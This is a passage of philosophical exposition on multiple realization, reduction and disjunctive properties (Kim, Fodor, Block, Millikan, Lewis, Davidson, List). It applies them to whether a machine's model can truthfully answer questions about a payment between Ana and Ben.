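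Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith tried to separate pain from N by appealing to explanation. If Mary walks down the street to buy an ice cream, her wanting one and believing that the shop sells them explains the walk, but "Mary is in physical state P1 or P2 or P3, and so on" does not. They argued that statements with such disjunctions can't be laws, because laws explain things.

Jaworski (2002), in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, showed that the example doesn't establish that the disjunction is what makes the explanation unsatisfying. A single exact description of Mary's neurons and muscles is just as unsatisfying, though it contains no "or". A long list of her possible motives is disjunctive but not obviously useless. Perhaps she wants an ice cream, or wants the people spying on her to think that she likes ice cream, or wants to see Pedro, who sells it. The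 physical vocabulary seems to be what disappoints us in the physical account. If using such vocabulary were enough to disqualify a law, physics would have no laws. Pereboom and Kornblith could claim only that physical disjunctions don't explain ordinary human actions, but then N could still be a kind in some other science. Jaworski added that people who want to reduce one theory to another may be content with a derivation that works, even if it gives them no intuitive grasp of why Mary went out.

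I think step 4 survives all of these replies, but it works in both directions. Kim admitted that if pain is a kind, N may be one too. He preferred to reason from N to pain because he took physical states to be more basic than psychological ones. But we can also start from psychology. If pains in very different animals keep having the same effects, that is evidence that pain is projectible and, by step 4, that N is too. Fodor thought that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains", so no argument like Kim's could settle the matter in advance.

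### What design and selection make realizers share

In the second half of his paper, Block asks how different the realizers of a function are likely to be. His Disney Principle is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that does a given job. Teacups can think in Disney films, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. Block guesses that no thinker could consist entirely of gas or liquid. The limits are likely to be narrower for more complex jobs.

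Natural selection, learning and deliberate design produce further similarities. Pens differ in their materials and in how they work, but people design them not to dissolve in ink. Eyes that evolved separately all have to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing too much information, and only some materials are transparent enough for this.

Block therefore distinguishes two sorts of features. *D properties* (for "design" and "Disney") come from selection, learning or design working within natural limits. *Realization properties* come from peculiarities of one realizer. His main example of a D property is a finding by the psychologist Roger Shepard about how animals and people generalize from one stimulus to another. The probability of responding to a new stimulus as to a familiar one falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in a psychological space:

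p(d) ≈ e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance and k is a positive constant. The pattern held in all the data Shepard had examined, including pigeons' perception of colours and people's perception of Morse code. Given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build the same curve into it. Block would expect to find the curve in the next evolved species, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

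Pain also has realization properties. Some American pilots who flew in unpressurized planes in the Second World War felt pain that dentists traced to old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Stimulation inside the nose had revived the pain. Natural selection is very unlikely to have favoured this effect, so we have little reason to expect it in a Martian.

Block concluded that being a kind is relative and comes in degrees. A category may project well for some features and poorly for others. Payment appears to be such a category. People have designed coins, cheques and cards to be hard to forge and acceptable to strangers, so it is reasonable to expect the same of the next means of payment, but not to expect it to work in a power cut just because coins do.

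Kim proposed the generalization that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety, and denied that evidence from humans would support it for Martians, whose brains are wired differently. Block answered that selection might well have produced the same connection in both species. But he also warned that stories about what selection favours are easy to invent. For example, pain that seizes a creature's attention might seem useful, but it could hinder a person running from a bear on a sprained ankle. We often can't tell which features of human pain are adaptations and which are by-products, so Block admitted that he didn't know how far Kim's picture is wrong.

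### Selection can also drive realizers apart

Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, was answering Lawrence Shapiro, who had argued that multiple realization is rarer than philosophers suppose. Shapiro had also argued that where different realizers do their job through one shared feature, such as the lens in different eyes, the function reduces to that feature. Rosenberg replied that selection acts only on effects. Two structures with the same effect on survival do equally well, whatever their other differences, so differences accumulate, and some affect how the structures work.

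Competition speeds up this divergence. Each new trait changes the surroundings of other organisms, which evolve countermeasures, and these call for new traits. Rosenberg's example is the gene. Biologists could once say that all genes consist of DNA. After retroviruses were discovered, they had to add RNA, which is also a nucleic acid. Prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, were a further exception, because in Rosenberg's view they pass on their shapes in a hereditary way without any nucleic acid. He expected that any generalization linking a function to its physical realizers would gather exceptions like these until its subject became extinct. In the social sciences this would happen much faster, because people respond quickly to one another's moves. For example, when criminals learned to copy the magnetic stripes on payment cards, banks added chips, and a rule for recognizing payments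 by the stripe went out of date.

But Rosenberg's argument applies best to generalizations about *how* a function works. It applies less to generalizations about the function's effects, because selection acts on those effects. Chips replaced magnetic stripes so that payment cards could keep doing the same job. A machine that had learned the physical signs of payment would need to keep revising its list, while a person who expected card holders to keep buying groceries would not have had to change that expectation. Still, selection requires only that a structure work well enough, so the effects of different realizers may match only roughly.

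### Kinds that history holds together

Ruth Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999) gives a different reason why we can sometimes generalize across varied things. It distinguishes *eternal kinds* from *historical kinds*. Samples of diethyl ether form an eternal kind. They have the same boiling point because they have the same inner nature, so a chemist need only measure one pure sample. Members of a historical kind are alike because they are copies of one another or of the same models, or because the same surroundings shaped them. Cats are an example, and so is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. The cars had the same weak fenders because they came from the same plans and the same or similar machines, so their owners could predict rust on one Valiant from rust on another. Copying is imperfect, so generalizations about historical kinds have exceptions, such as Manx cats, which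 have no tails.

Jade is neither sort of kind. Whatever jadeite and nephrite have in common has a separate explanation in each. Millikan thought the same would be true of a general category of minds. She agreed with Kim that humans, Martians and robots could not share a single empirical psychology, at least if nobody had copied the robots' design from humans or Martians. They might all satisfy the same functional definition, but what follows from a definition is not a discovery, and satisfying it gives no reason to expect any further similarity.

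This is also an objection to the appeal to selection. Selection may explain why different mechanisms perform the same function, but the question is whether things with that function will share anything else. Fish, penguins and otters swim with strikingly similar motions, but frogs do not. Block could reply that natural limits sometimes force further similarities, as in Shepard's curve. Millikan allowed that unrelated species in similar conditions often have features in common, but denied that such comparisons amount to laws. They seem to disagree partly about how many such similarities there are, and neither was in a position to count them.

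Payment fits Millikan's account well, because people design each new means of payment to do what the old ones did, often within the same banks and under the same laws. She also observed that when social scientists generalize across very different cultures, the cases are linked mainly by human psychology. That would explain why one could reason from silver coins to wampum, since the people who hoarded them were much the same. Kim could agree, because the total realizer of a payment includes the people and institutions around it, so the realizers are less varied than a list of materials suggests. Neither he nor Millikan would extend the inference to Martian money.

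Millikan started from Richard Boyd's view that some kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism maintains them. Molina Marchese (2024) applies this idea to disjunctive properties and argues that they can be natural kinds. If so, Fodor was wrong to assume that a disjunction of varied realizers can't be one.

### Do different causal powers make different kinds?

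The causal half of Kim's argument starts from the principle that science sorts things by their causal powers, which he took to be widely accepted (Fodor had endorsed a version of it). He defended step 6, the *Causal Inheritance Principle*, by arguing that if it were false, a pain would have powers that its neural realizer lacks, and nothing at the lower level would account for them. Kim thought no serious physicalist could accept that. Step 7 was supposed to follow. Pains with the same realizer would belong together and pains with different realizers would belong apart, because each kind of realizer is a distinct causal kind.

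McClamrock located the error in step 7, which has two readings:

- *Weak:* some causal classification groups pains together exactly when their realizers are of the same physical type.
- *Strong:* every causal classification does so.

The weak reading follows from what Kim had said, since a complete physical description of each realizer would provide such a classification. But to show that pain is not a causal kind at all, Kim needs the strong reading, which McClamrock argued is false. A classification of orbiting bodies by mass, position and movement is causal, even though it leaves out what the bodies are made of. Two pains can differ in their complete causal powers and still share the powers that matter to psychology. The shared powers are among those the realizers already have, so nothing has to emerge magically.

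While a computer program runs, one of its variables may move from one place in memory to another, or from memory to disk, and may be compressed. The physical states that realize it typically share nothing that distinguishes them from the states that realize other variables. They count as the same variable because of their role in the program. Conversely, the same processor operation can carry a digit in one calculation and add a letter to a line of text in another, just as Ana can put coins in Ben's hand to pay him or to have him hold them while she ties her shoe.

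The *subset view* of realization makes this reply more exact. On this view, a higher-level property confers only some of the causal powers that each of its realizers confers. If Nh and Nm both make a creature pull its limb away, but only Nh produces a certain pattern on a human brain scan, then pain confers the first power and not the second. A disjunctive property could be real if its disjuncts had enough powers in common. *The Subset View of Realization* names Lenny Clapp, who defended the view in 2001, among its main supporters, and discusses several problems for it, including projectibility and spurious kinds. Sharing enough powers to be a real property may not make a disjunction a kind. An anchor and a piano can both sink and break a toe, but "anchor or piano" is hardly a kind for any science.

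Block also questioned whether the causal and evidential arguments concern the same thing. Kim linked them by arguing that causal powers involve laws and that laws are projectible. But pens are projectible in some respects because designers keep combining the same features, and it is doubtful that being a pen, as such, causes anything. If it doesn't, a category could be useful for prediction without meeting Kim's causal standard.

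### Local reduction and what autonomy amounts to

In place of a general psychology, Kim proposed *local reduction*. For each species S and each mental state M, there would be a restricted bridge law:

If a creature belongs to S, then it is in M if and only if it is in P.

P is whatever physical state realizes M in that species. With enough of these laws, we could derive human psychology from human neuroscience, and Martian psychology from Martian neuroscience. If both species had the same psychology, it would be reduced twice, with a different explanation for each species. Kim pointed out that Fodor already accepted explanations of this sort but declined to call them reductions. The physical condition must be necessary as well as sufficient within each species. An engineer building a creature that feels pain would have to control both when pain occurred and when it didn't.

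Individuals differ too, and an injured brain may recover an ability in a new way. Kim replied by narrowing the group until its members share a realizer. He thought researchers would hardly look for the neural basis of human abilities if people weren't alike enough to make the search worthwhile, but he admitted that this likeness is contingent. Block continued the narrowing, from human pain to "Ned-pain" and then to "Ned-pain-now". Species is the wrong way to divide up payment, since Ana alone uses several realizers in one week. A local reduction would need a separate rule for each means of payment, such as coins or cheques. These rules would give correct answers for the means they cover but no answer for a new one.

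Block had earlier asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answered that they share the pattern of causes and effects in the functional definition. They may have nothing *intrinsic* in common, but functionalists never said that they did. This seems a fair answer, and it gives the machine something to look for beyond its list of realizers.

Fodor admitted he couldn't explain why there are reliable higher-level regularities at all when their physical mechanisms vary so much. *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer, 2009) quotes him as saying, "I don't even know how to think about why." Loewer separated two claims people make when they call a special science autonomous. On the metaphysical version, its kinds and laws are something over and above those of physics. On the "light" version, physics fixes all the laws there are, but the special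 sciences have their own concepts and evidence. For example, biologists could have good evidence for Mendel's laws of inheritance without knowing how physics makes them true.

Loewer attributed the metaphysical version to Fodor and called it "immensely implausible". If the laws of physics completely determine how the particles in an economy move, it is hard to see how anything but physics could make Gresham's law a law. The light version avoids this problem and is compatible with all that McClamrock and Block said against Kim. Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, goes further and argues that we can explain autonomy in lower-level terms without explaining it away. He argues that nerve signals are autonomous from the motions of individual ions across the cell membrane, and that this is compatible with a reductive explanation of the signals. Multiple realization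 may not be the main source of autonomy. According to *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, even if mental processes turned out to be abstract computations that almost anything could carry out, that wouldn't explain why we have geology or meteorology.

### A concept can survive without a kind

Kim's argument is weakest at step 7, which follows only on McClamrock's weak reading. Steps 5 and 6 can hold without it, although Block's example of pens suggests that step 5 doesn't cover every category worth generalizing over. In the evidential half, steps 1 and 4 hold. If pain is projectible across its realizers, so is the physical disjunction, and Fodor can't reject reduction on the ground that the disjunction isn't a kind. Steps 2 and 3 hold only in part, because projectibility comes in degrees and depends on the feature in question. Step 3 is right about revived dental pain and probably wrong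 about Shepard's curve. Kim's conclusion is therefore true of some generalizations about pain and false of others. Whether to call the result a reduction is, as Block said, largely a matter of terminology.

Kim didn't think his conclusion made talk of pain empty. He distinguished *concepts*, which belong with the meanings of words, from *properties* and *kinds*, which are features of the world. Socrates had the concept of water but not the concept of H2O, although the property of being water is arguably just the property of being H2O. Likewise, English speakers share a concept of jade because they share criteria for calling something jade, whether or not the concept picks out a single kind of stone. Kim said we could either accept disjunctive kinds and count pain as one, or say that the general concept of pain doesn't correspond to any one property. He found both options troubling and endorsed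 neither.

On either option, people are still sometimes in pain. Kim contrasted his position with the view that we should stop believing in minds, as we did with witches and phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He put pain "on a par with jade, tables, and adding machines". There are no scientific laws about tables as such, but nobody concludes that there are no tables. So even if Kim were right at every step, "Ana paid Ben" would be no more suspect than "there is a table in the kitchen", though we could infer less from it. Kim advised anyone who insisted on a general psychology to treat it as a set of separate theories joined by "and", and to be careful with inductions from one to another.

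## Can an answer be true when no single machine category makes it true?

"Did Ana pay Ben?" asks about one event, so "yes" can be true even if payments in general have nothing physical in common. The argument has three steps:

1. The concept of payment applies to any event that meets a certain functional condition (roughly, that it moves money to discharge a debt).
2. Something in the machine's model of Tuesday meets this condition, namely a signed cheque and the ledger entries that follow from it, in the circumstances created by the loan.
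3. The machine's model is right about Tuesday.

It follows that Ana paid Ben on Tuesday. Coins, beads and other forms of payment don't appear in any of the steps. One instance is enough to establish that something meets the condition, however little that instance resembles the others.

In *Reduction of Mind*, the philosopher David Lewis (1994) gave a reason to think that lower-level facts settle "no" answers as well as "yes" answers. He compared the world to a picture made of light and dark pixels, whose overall look cannot change unless some pixel changes. Every arrangement of pixels either guarantees a given feature of the picture or rules it out. Lewis thought mental features depend on fundamental physics in the same way. He added that the physical conditions for a feature might be very complicated and miscellaneous, but that this doesn't matter if we only want to know how the feature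 fits into a physical world.

The pixel example also shows how little one can learn from the lower level alone about which features people care about. A million pixels, each light or dark, can form 2^1,000,000 pictures. Each set of these pictures corresponds to a feature, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) features, and people have words for hardly any of them. Similarly, c⁻¹(Paid) is one of an enormous number of sets of machine states. The person who asks the question supplies the functional condition in step 1, which singles out this set.

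John Heil, whom Marshall interviewed in *The Universe as We Find It*, puts this in terms of *truthmakers*, the things in the world that make claims true. If someone correctly says that something is a tomato, the truthmaker is the tomato. Physics might reveal that the tomato is a cloud of particles or a disturbance in a field, but people can pick it or slice it without knowing which. Heil adds that a truth requires both a representation and a way the world is. In the payment example, the question supplies the representation and the machine's model describes the way the world is. A wax tomato has the right shape but isn't a tomato, since its particles interact differently and have a different history. The coins Ben holds while Ana ties her shoe aren't a payment, for much the same reason.

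### Four accounts of what "payment" stands for

The argument leaves open what the word "payment" stands for. Philosophers have proposed at least four accounts of such words, mostly using pain as their example.

The first is that payment is a *disjunctive property*, the property of being P1 or P2 or P3 and so on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from David Armstrong, who held that a property must be the same in all its instances. If Monday's event has the property because of coins and Tuesday's because of a cheque, it is unclear what the two events share. Lenny Clapp replied that a red thing and a blue thing are both coloured, although one is coloured by being red and the other by being blue. His example shows that things can share a property they have in different ways, but not that every list joined by "or" corresponds to such a property.

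The second account treats payment as a second-order property, the property of having some other property that plays the right role. The encyclopedia illustrates Putnam's version with a theory that defines being in pain as being in some state that leads to a second state with probability 0.73, given a certain kind of stimulus. If a man called Alexander has a brain state B5 that leads to his brain state B67 with probability 0.73, given the neural stimulus B4, then these three states together satisfy the definition. Any other three states with the same relations would also satisfy it.

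Lewis identified pain with whatever plays the role. In 1972 Lewis defined a mental state as the occupant of a causal role, and his later paper sets out the resulting argument:

- Pain is the state that occupies the pain role (by definition).
- Neural state P occupies the pain role (by science).
- So pain is neural state P.

The conclusion could have been false, because something else might have filled the role, and in other creatures something else may well fill it. Lewis compared this to a lottery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks. In the same way, pain can be one state in humans and another in molluscs.

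On the fourth account, people share criteria for using a word, but no single property corresponds to it. Kim left this open as one of two options, and Heil defends a version of it. Heil thinks "is in pain" covers a family of similar properties. He told Marshall that philosophers are wrong to conclude that it names a single "higher-level" property just because it can't be translated into physical terms and the creatures it applies to share no one physical property. He agrees with Fodor that physics can't replace the categories of economics, but he thinks this is a fact about categories and implies nothing about what exists.

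*Functionalism and Properties* sets out the disagreement as two principles:

- **(P)** Every predicate that is true of something refers to a property.
- **(P\*)** Every predicate that is true of something applies to it because of its properties.

Heil rejects (P) and accepts (P\*). Putnam defended (P) in a reply to Heil, saying that its instances are theorems of the best formal theory of properties he knew. But Putnam used "properties" to mean something very close to the meanings of predicates, and *Functionalism and Properties* objects that this makes (P) true by definition. A comment on the same page gives E. J. Lowe's counterexample. Some properties don't apply to themselves, so the predicate "does not apply to itself" is true of them. If that predicate referred to a property, the property would apply to itself exactly when it didn't.

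Hoffmann (2006), in *Can Heil's ontological conception accommodate complex properties?*, argued that Heil's account threatens to eliminate complex things unless he adds a separate theory of configurations. Heil insists that the cloud of particles making up a tomato is real. But a payment is more scattered than a tomato, and it is harder to say which configuration it is without mentioning debts and money.

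### Where Lewis's account gives a different answer

For most single yes-or-no questions, it makes no difference which account is correct. Call Tuesday's realizer P2:

- If P2 occurred, then P1 or P2 or P3 occurred.
- If P2 plays the payment role, then the event has some property that plays it.
- If P2 occupies the role for cheques, then on an account like Lewis's P2 is what payment is in that setting.
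- If P2 meets the shared criteria for payment, then it makes "Ana paid Ben" true even if there is no property of being a payment.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the second and third accounts to two views of geometry. A Platonist thinks "rectangle" refers to an abstract object, while an Aristotelian thinks it is a way of referring to concrete things by their dimensions. Both would call the same tabletop rectangular. The first account agrees with the others only if its disjunction includes every possible realizer. If the disjunction left out phone taps, the answer for a phone tap would be "no" on the first account and "yes" on the other three.

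Lewis's account differs from the others because he wanted to allow for two unusual cases. One is a Martian whose pain is the inflation of cavities in its feet. The other is a madman who is in the same neural state as other people in pain, but without its usual causes or effects. The second-order account counts the Martian as being in pain, but not the madman, since nothing in him plays the pain role. Simply identifying pain with a human neural state counts the madman but not the Martian. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis made the answer depend on a population. As Eichman (2005) reports in *Identifying Pain*, Lewis held that someone is in pain if and only if they are in the state that occupies the pain role *for the appropriate population*. The madman is in pain because his state plays that role in most other humans.

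*David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) discusses four considerations that determine which population is appropriate. The population should perhaps be us, since pain is our concept. It should perhaps be one the individual belongs to, preferably one in which the individual is not exceptional, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. These considerations can conflict, as they do for a mad Martian. The human population is us and is a natural kind. The Martian population includes the mad Martian and is also a natural kind. The population of mad Martians includes the mad Martian, who is not exceptional in it. Each population meets two of the four conditions, so the three tie if all four count equally.

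Lewis's account also makes one creature's pain depend on facts about other creatures. In principle, one could relieve somebody's pain by killing other people, as the title of the 2011 piece suggests. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that the problem is more general, and that the account would let us interpret anybody as being in pain or in pleasure. If that is correct, questions about pain have no determinate answers even in ordinary cases.

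Lewis offered this account for mental states, and it works badly for payment. If Ana's cheque bounces, she hasn't paid Ben, even though handing over a signed cheque usually discharges a debt among people like her. But we often count a state as pain even when it doesn't have its usual effects. Lewis allowed for a completely paralysed person who has a rich mental life but no tendency to behave in any way, and few people would deny that such a person could be in pain. The machine's answer therefore has to reflect whether a human concept depends on what this particular event does or on what events of its type usually do.

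### Davidson's identity without laws

We might expect that nobody could identify particular payments with particular physical events without first finding laws that connect the two types. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), argued that the identity of mental and physical events follows partly from the *absence* of such laws. He started from three principles that appear to conflict:

- Some mental events cause physical events or have physical causes. For example, if somebody sank the *Bismarck*, then perceptions and decisions helped to cause the sinking.
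- Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events.
- There are no strict laws by which we can predict or explain mental events.

If a decision helps to sink a ship, the second principle seems to require a strict law connecting decisions with sinkings, which the third principle rules out. Davidson answered that a law covers events only under certain descriptions. The decision and the sinking must have *some* descriptions that fit a strict law, but those descriptions needn't include the word "decision". Davidson thought only physics could supply strict laws, since too much that affects the mind comes from outside it. The decision must therefore have a physical description, and an event with a physical description is a physical event. Davidson called this position *anomalous monism*.

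The theory applies better to payment than to pain. Davidson counted intentional actions as mental, and paying a debt is normally one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that his argument doesn't cover pains and tickles, because his case for the third principle depends on the rationality of beliefs and desires.

To support that principle, Davidson imagined trying to say, without any mental terms, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. We might say that he makes the sound "Yes" when he hears the sound "Is there life on Mars?" But this shows what he believes only if he understands English and meant to answer. Each correction adds another mental condition. Ana's coins raise the same difficulty, because they pay off the loan only if she means them to, and we can judge what she means only from what else she believes and wants. Davidson admitted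 that none of this proves the principle.

He allowed that physical terms could pick out each mental event, and even that some physical predicate might be true of exactly the events that fall under a given mental term, though it would be "a lengthy and uninstructive alternation" (a long list joined by "or"). He denied only that the match would be a strict law. His view is also compatible with supervenience, so it gives no reason to doubt that the translation map c exists.

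But token identity helps a machine very little in answering. Davidson pointed out that even if every mental event were a physical event, someone could know the entire physical history of the world and still be unable to predict or explain a single mental event described as mental. The machine's record may include Ana's payment only as a change in certain ledgers. Lewis (1983), in his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, described a similar gap in an imaginary device that combines a data bank with a pattern recognizer. The device could have a full description of a pattern in its data bank yet be unable to recognize the pattern, because the recognizer had never encountered it.

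### Is identity necessary?

Davidson gave no argument for his first two principles in the paper, so he called his proof of identity conditional. If causes don't always fall under strict laws, the proof fails. The machine's "yes" can still be true, because step 2 requires only that the realizer be enough for a payment.

Whether Monday's payment is the same event as the passing of the coins depends partly on how we count events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson first held that events are identical if they have all the same causes and effects, and later that they are identical if they occupy the same region of space and time. Somebody who flips a switch, lights up a room and alerts a burglar may have done one thing that we can describe in three ways. On Kim's stricter test, *a*'s being F is the same event as *b*'s being G only if *a* is *b* and being F is the same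 property as being G. Since paying isn't the same property as handing over coins, Ana's paying and her handing over the coins would be two events. But if handing over the coins is enough for paying in the circumstances, "yes" is true on Kim's test as well.

An instance of one property can be sufficient for an instance of another without being identical to it. On the subset view, pain has only some of its realizer's causal powers, so the two are different properties. But *The Subset View of Realization* points out that wherever the realizer occurs, pain occurs too. Sydney Shoemaker suggested that the instance of the realized property is something like a part of the instance of its realizer, as being scarlet is in part being red. We can know that a scarlet scarf is red without deciding whether its being scarlet is identical to its being red.

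The coins passed from hand to hand in a few seconds at a café table, and that event could well be identical to the payment. But it is only the core realizer, and it doesn't make the answer true by itself. The total realizer is sufficient, though it is a less plausible candidate for identity because nobody would say that Monday's payment began with the loan on Friday or took place partly inside the central bank. A machine that searched only for something identical to the payment could easily leave out the circumstances that made it a payment.

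### From one payment to payments in general

Some questions about payments require more than a *token-level match*, which in the table means that the machine can determine whether each event in its model amounts to a payment.

| Question | What settles the answer | Is a token-level match enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ana pay Ben? | Whether anything that happened meets the functional condition | Yes |
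| How many payments did she make this week? | Which events meet it, and which records belong to the same payment | Yes, with a rule for grouping the records |
| Is this the same sort of thing as last time? | Whether both events are payments, or whether they are alike in some further way | Yes for the first meaning, but the second also requires a comparison of the realizers |
| Do payments generally settle disputes? | What followed past payments, or what will follow future ones | Yes for the past, but a forecast requires a category that is projectible in this respect |
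| Why did it happen? | What caused this event, or what pattern it belongs to | Yes for the cause, but a general pattern requires a kind |

Suppose Ana hands Ben ten coins on Monday, and on Tuesday the bank records her cheque to him as three ledger entries. One takes money out of her account, one passes it through a clearing account, and one adds it to Ben's. A machine that counted every coin and every entry would get thirteen, but Ana made two payments. Davidson's tests for events don't help. The three entries have different effects and are in different places, so under both tests they are three events, none of which is a payment by itself. The machine needs a rule from human practice that groups the entries into one payment, and the map c has to include that rule. In Christiano's scheme, c produces a human state in which Monday's and Tuesday's payments are two events, and the Answer function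 only has to count them.

"Is this the same sort of thing as last time?" can mean "Does it have the same role?" or "Does it also have the same realizer?" Lewis wrote that part of the role of pain is to let people recognize it when it returns, and he described what they recognize as "the same realizer of the same role". When one person's pain returns, the role and the realizer are usually both the same. Ana's payments had the same role on both days but different realizers. Ben may only want to know whether she has paid him again, while his accountant may want to know whether she used cash again.

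The four accounts also disagree about what the two payments have in common. On the disjunctive and second-order accounts, they share a property. On an account like Lewis's, "payment" would stand for a different state in each case. Heil would say that the payments have similar properties, and he told Marshall that properties are similar or dissimilar in themselves, without sharing a further property. The machine can avoid this dispute by replying, "It was another payment, but this time by cheque," because all four accounts allow that reply to be true.

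The question about disputes is different. Suppose 900 people paid in coins and 95% of their disputes ended, while 100 people paid by cheque and only half of theirs did. That makes 855 + 50 = 905 settled disputes out of 1,000, so it is true that these payments generally settled disputes. Suppose that next year 100 people pay in coins and 900 by cheque. If each method works as well as before, only 95 + 450 = 545 disputes will end. A token-level match is enough for the machine to get the first figure right, but not to predict whether the figure will be the same next year.

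Listing the realizers wouldn't solve this problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Fodor preferred a closed generalization, such as "payments settle disputes", to an open one, which replaces "payments" with an open-ended list of realizers. He argued that scientists should adopt the strongest generalization their evidence supports, which is the closed one. Fodor recognized, as the encyclopedia notes, that this rule about method doesn't prove that no law contains such a list. A rough generalization can still be useful, and Davidson thought that most practical knowledge is of this kind. Past cases give us reason to expect similar ones, although we may be unable to make the generalization exact without switching vocabulary.

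"Why did it happen?" may be a question about Ana's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of a man who wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave to somebody, but moves his hand for only one of these reasons. Davidson argued that the real reason is the one that caused the movement. If so, "she paid because she wanted to keep her promise" can be true because of the particular states that caused her to pay. The machine can get this right with a token-level match, as long as c covers desires as well as payments.

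Naming a cause doesn't always explain its effect, however. Suppose a bomb destroys a bridge, and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day. Then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse, but someone told only that wouldn't understand why it fell. Similarly, a machine might correctly tell Ana and Ben that a change in ledger entry 4,071 ended their quarrel without helping them understand why it ended.

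Other explanations depend on what different cases share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which a pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. We expect another 1 because we know what people do when they have seen an accident and know the emergency number. Pylyshyn argued that an account of the pedestrian's nerves and muscles would miss this generalization, since people can learn the number, notice an accident and dial in many physically different ways. *The Subset View of Realization* similarly argues that a realizer can explain why one system has a certain power, but that we need the shared property to explain why several different systems have it. If Ben asks whether the quarrel would also have ended had Ana paid by phone, the machine has to reason about a payment that never happened, and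 the ledger entries for the cheque aren't enough to answer him.

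## Can an open-ended disjunction be stated or computed in the machine's own terms?

To count Ana's payments this week, the machine has to identify which events in its model are payments. It can't check each event against a complete list of realizers, because nobody can supply one.

Kim saw no problem with an infinite disjunction of pain's realizers, and wrote that even an open-ended one "will not affect the metaphysics of the situation". Block agreed that infinity alone does not defeat the case for reduction. He added that the disjunction might not be infinite, since for all we know the universe is finite in space and time.

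Both philosophers were asking what pain is, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether anybody could write the disjunction down. But a machine has limited memory and time, so it needs either a finite definition of payment in its own vocabulary or a finite procedure that separates payments from other events. The set c⁻¹(Paid) can exist even if there is no such definition or procedure.

### What an infinite definition is worth

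The infinite disjunction is easy to construct. Joining all the lower-level properties of a possible payment with "and" gives a complete description of that payment, and joining the descriptions of all possible payments with "or" gives the disjunction. If payment supervenes on the lower-level properties, the disjunction is true of every payment and of nothing else.

Glanzberg (2018), in *Supervenience and Infinitary Logic*, showed that this freedom lets us define far too much. If every object has a name, any collection of objects has a definition of the form "it is this one, or that one, or …". Sometimes we don't even need names. Suppose objects lie along a line like the fractions, and we can describe an object only as lying in some interval, such as the one between 0 and 1. No single interval picks out the object at ½, but an infinite "and" does, because only that object lies in *all* the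 intervals that contain ½. We can then join such descriptions with an infinite "or" to define any collection of objects we like. In this way, we could use the terms of physics to "define" a group of things that have nothing in common except that they appear on a random list. Glanzberg concluded that unlimited infinite combination is really set theory, applied to properties.

So we would learn very little about payment from an infinite definition of it, since a random collection can have one too. In *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, Leuenberger (2018) argued that if there is no upper limit on how many things a possible world can contain, the lower-level facts fix some properties that can't be defined even by formulas with infinitely many disjuncts and variables. A machine with finite memory will never get near the limits of infinite formulas, so the more urgent question is what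 it can do with finite ones.

### List's counting argument

List (2019), in *Levels*, argued that there are too few finite sentences to go round. His argument runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many possible lower-level worlds, because the laws of nature allow infinitely many starting conditions.
2. The lower-level language is *countable*, which means that we could number its sentences 1, 2, 3 and so on. English is countable, and so are the familiar languages of logic.
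3. An infinite set has *uncountably* many subsets, which means that no such numbering could include them all. If somebody offered a numbered list of sets of worlds, we could build a set that is missing from it by including world 1 exactly if the first set leaves it out, world 2 exactly if the second set leaves it out, and so on.
4. Each sentence describes only one set of worlds, namely those in which it is true. Almost all sets of worlds therefore have no sentence that describes them.
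5. Supervenience guarantees that each higher-level sentence corresponds to some set of lower-level worlds, but not that this set is one of the few with a description.

In symbols, let σ be the map from lower-level worlds to higher-level ones, and let [φ] be the set of worlds in which the sentence φ is true. List called a higher-level sentence φ′ reducible if some lower-level sentence φ satisfies:

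[φ] = σ⁻¹([φ′])

The right-hand side always exists, but there may be no φ to put on the left. List allowed that two levels could be so well aligned that every higher-level sentence has a translation, but he thought this would be a "cosmic coincidence".

The argument shows that lower-level facts can settle a higher-level fact that no lower-level sentence expresses, but it is much weaker evidence that payment is such a case. Almost all numbers between 0 and 1 also lack a finite description, yet one third and π/4 have one, as does every other number anyone has ever mentioned. Human languages, too, have only countably many sentences, so people can ask about only a small fraction of the sets of worlds, and those sets are not a random selection.

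Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019), in *Extending List's Levels*, describe a case in which translation fails. The lower-level language has infinitely many basic sentences, P0, P1, P2 and so on, which it can combine with "and", "or" and "not". The higher level has one basic sentence, F, which is true exactly when every P is true. For example, if Ana has a loan with no end date, P0 could mean that she pays the first instalment, P1 that she pays the second, and so on, and F would mean that she never defaults.

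No finite lower-level sentence is equivalent to F. Any such sentence mentions only finitely many instalments, so it leaves one out, say P1000. F is true if Ana pays every instalment and false if she misses only P1000, but the sentence has the same truth value in both cases.

This result depends on how limited the lower-level language is. If it contained the word "every", it could express F as "Ana pays every instalment". So we should ask what a richer language could define before we conclude that payment has no finite definition.

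### Beth's theorem

The standard richer language is *first-order logic*, which adds "every" and "some", applied to individual objects, to "and", "or" and "not". A *model* of a first-order theory is any arrangement of objects in which all the theory's sentences are true. There are two ways for such a theory to define a term like "payment":

- *Implicit definition:* any two models with the same objects and the same lower-level facts also agree about which objects are payments.
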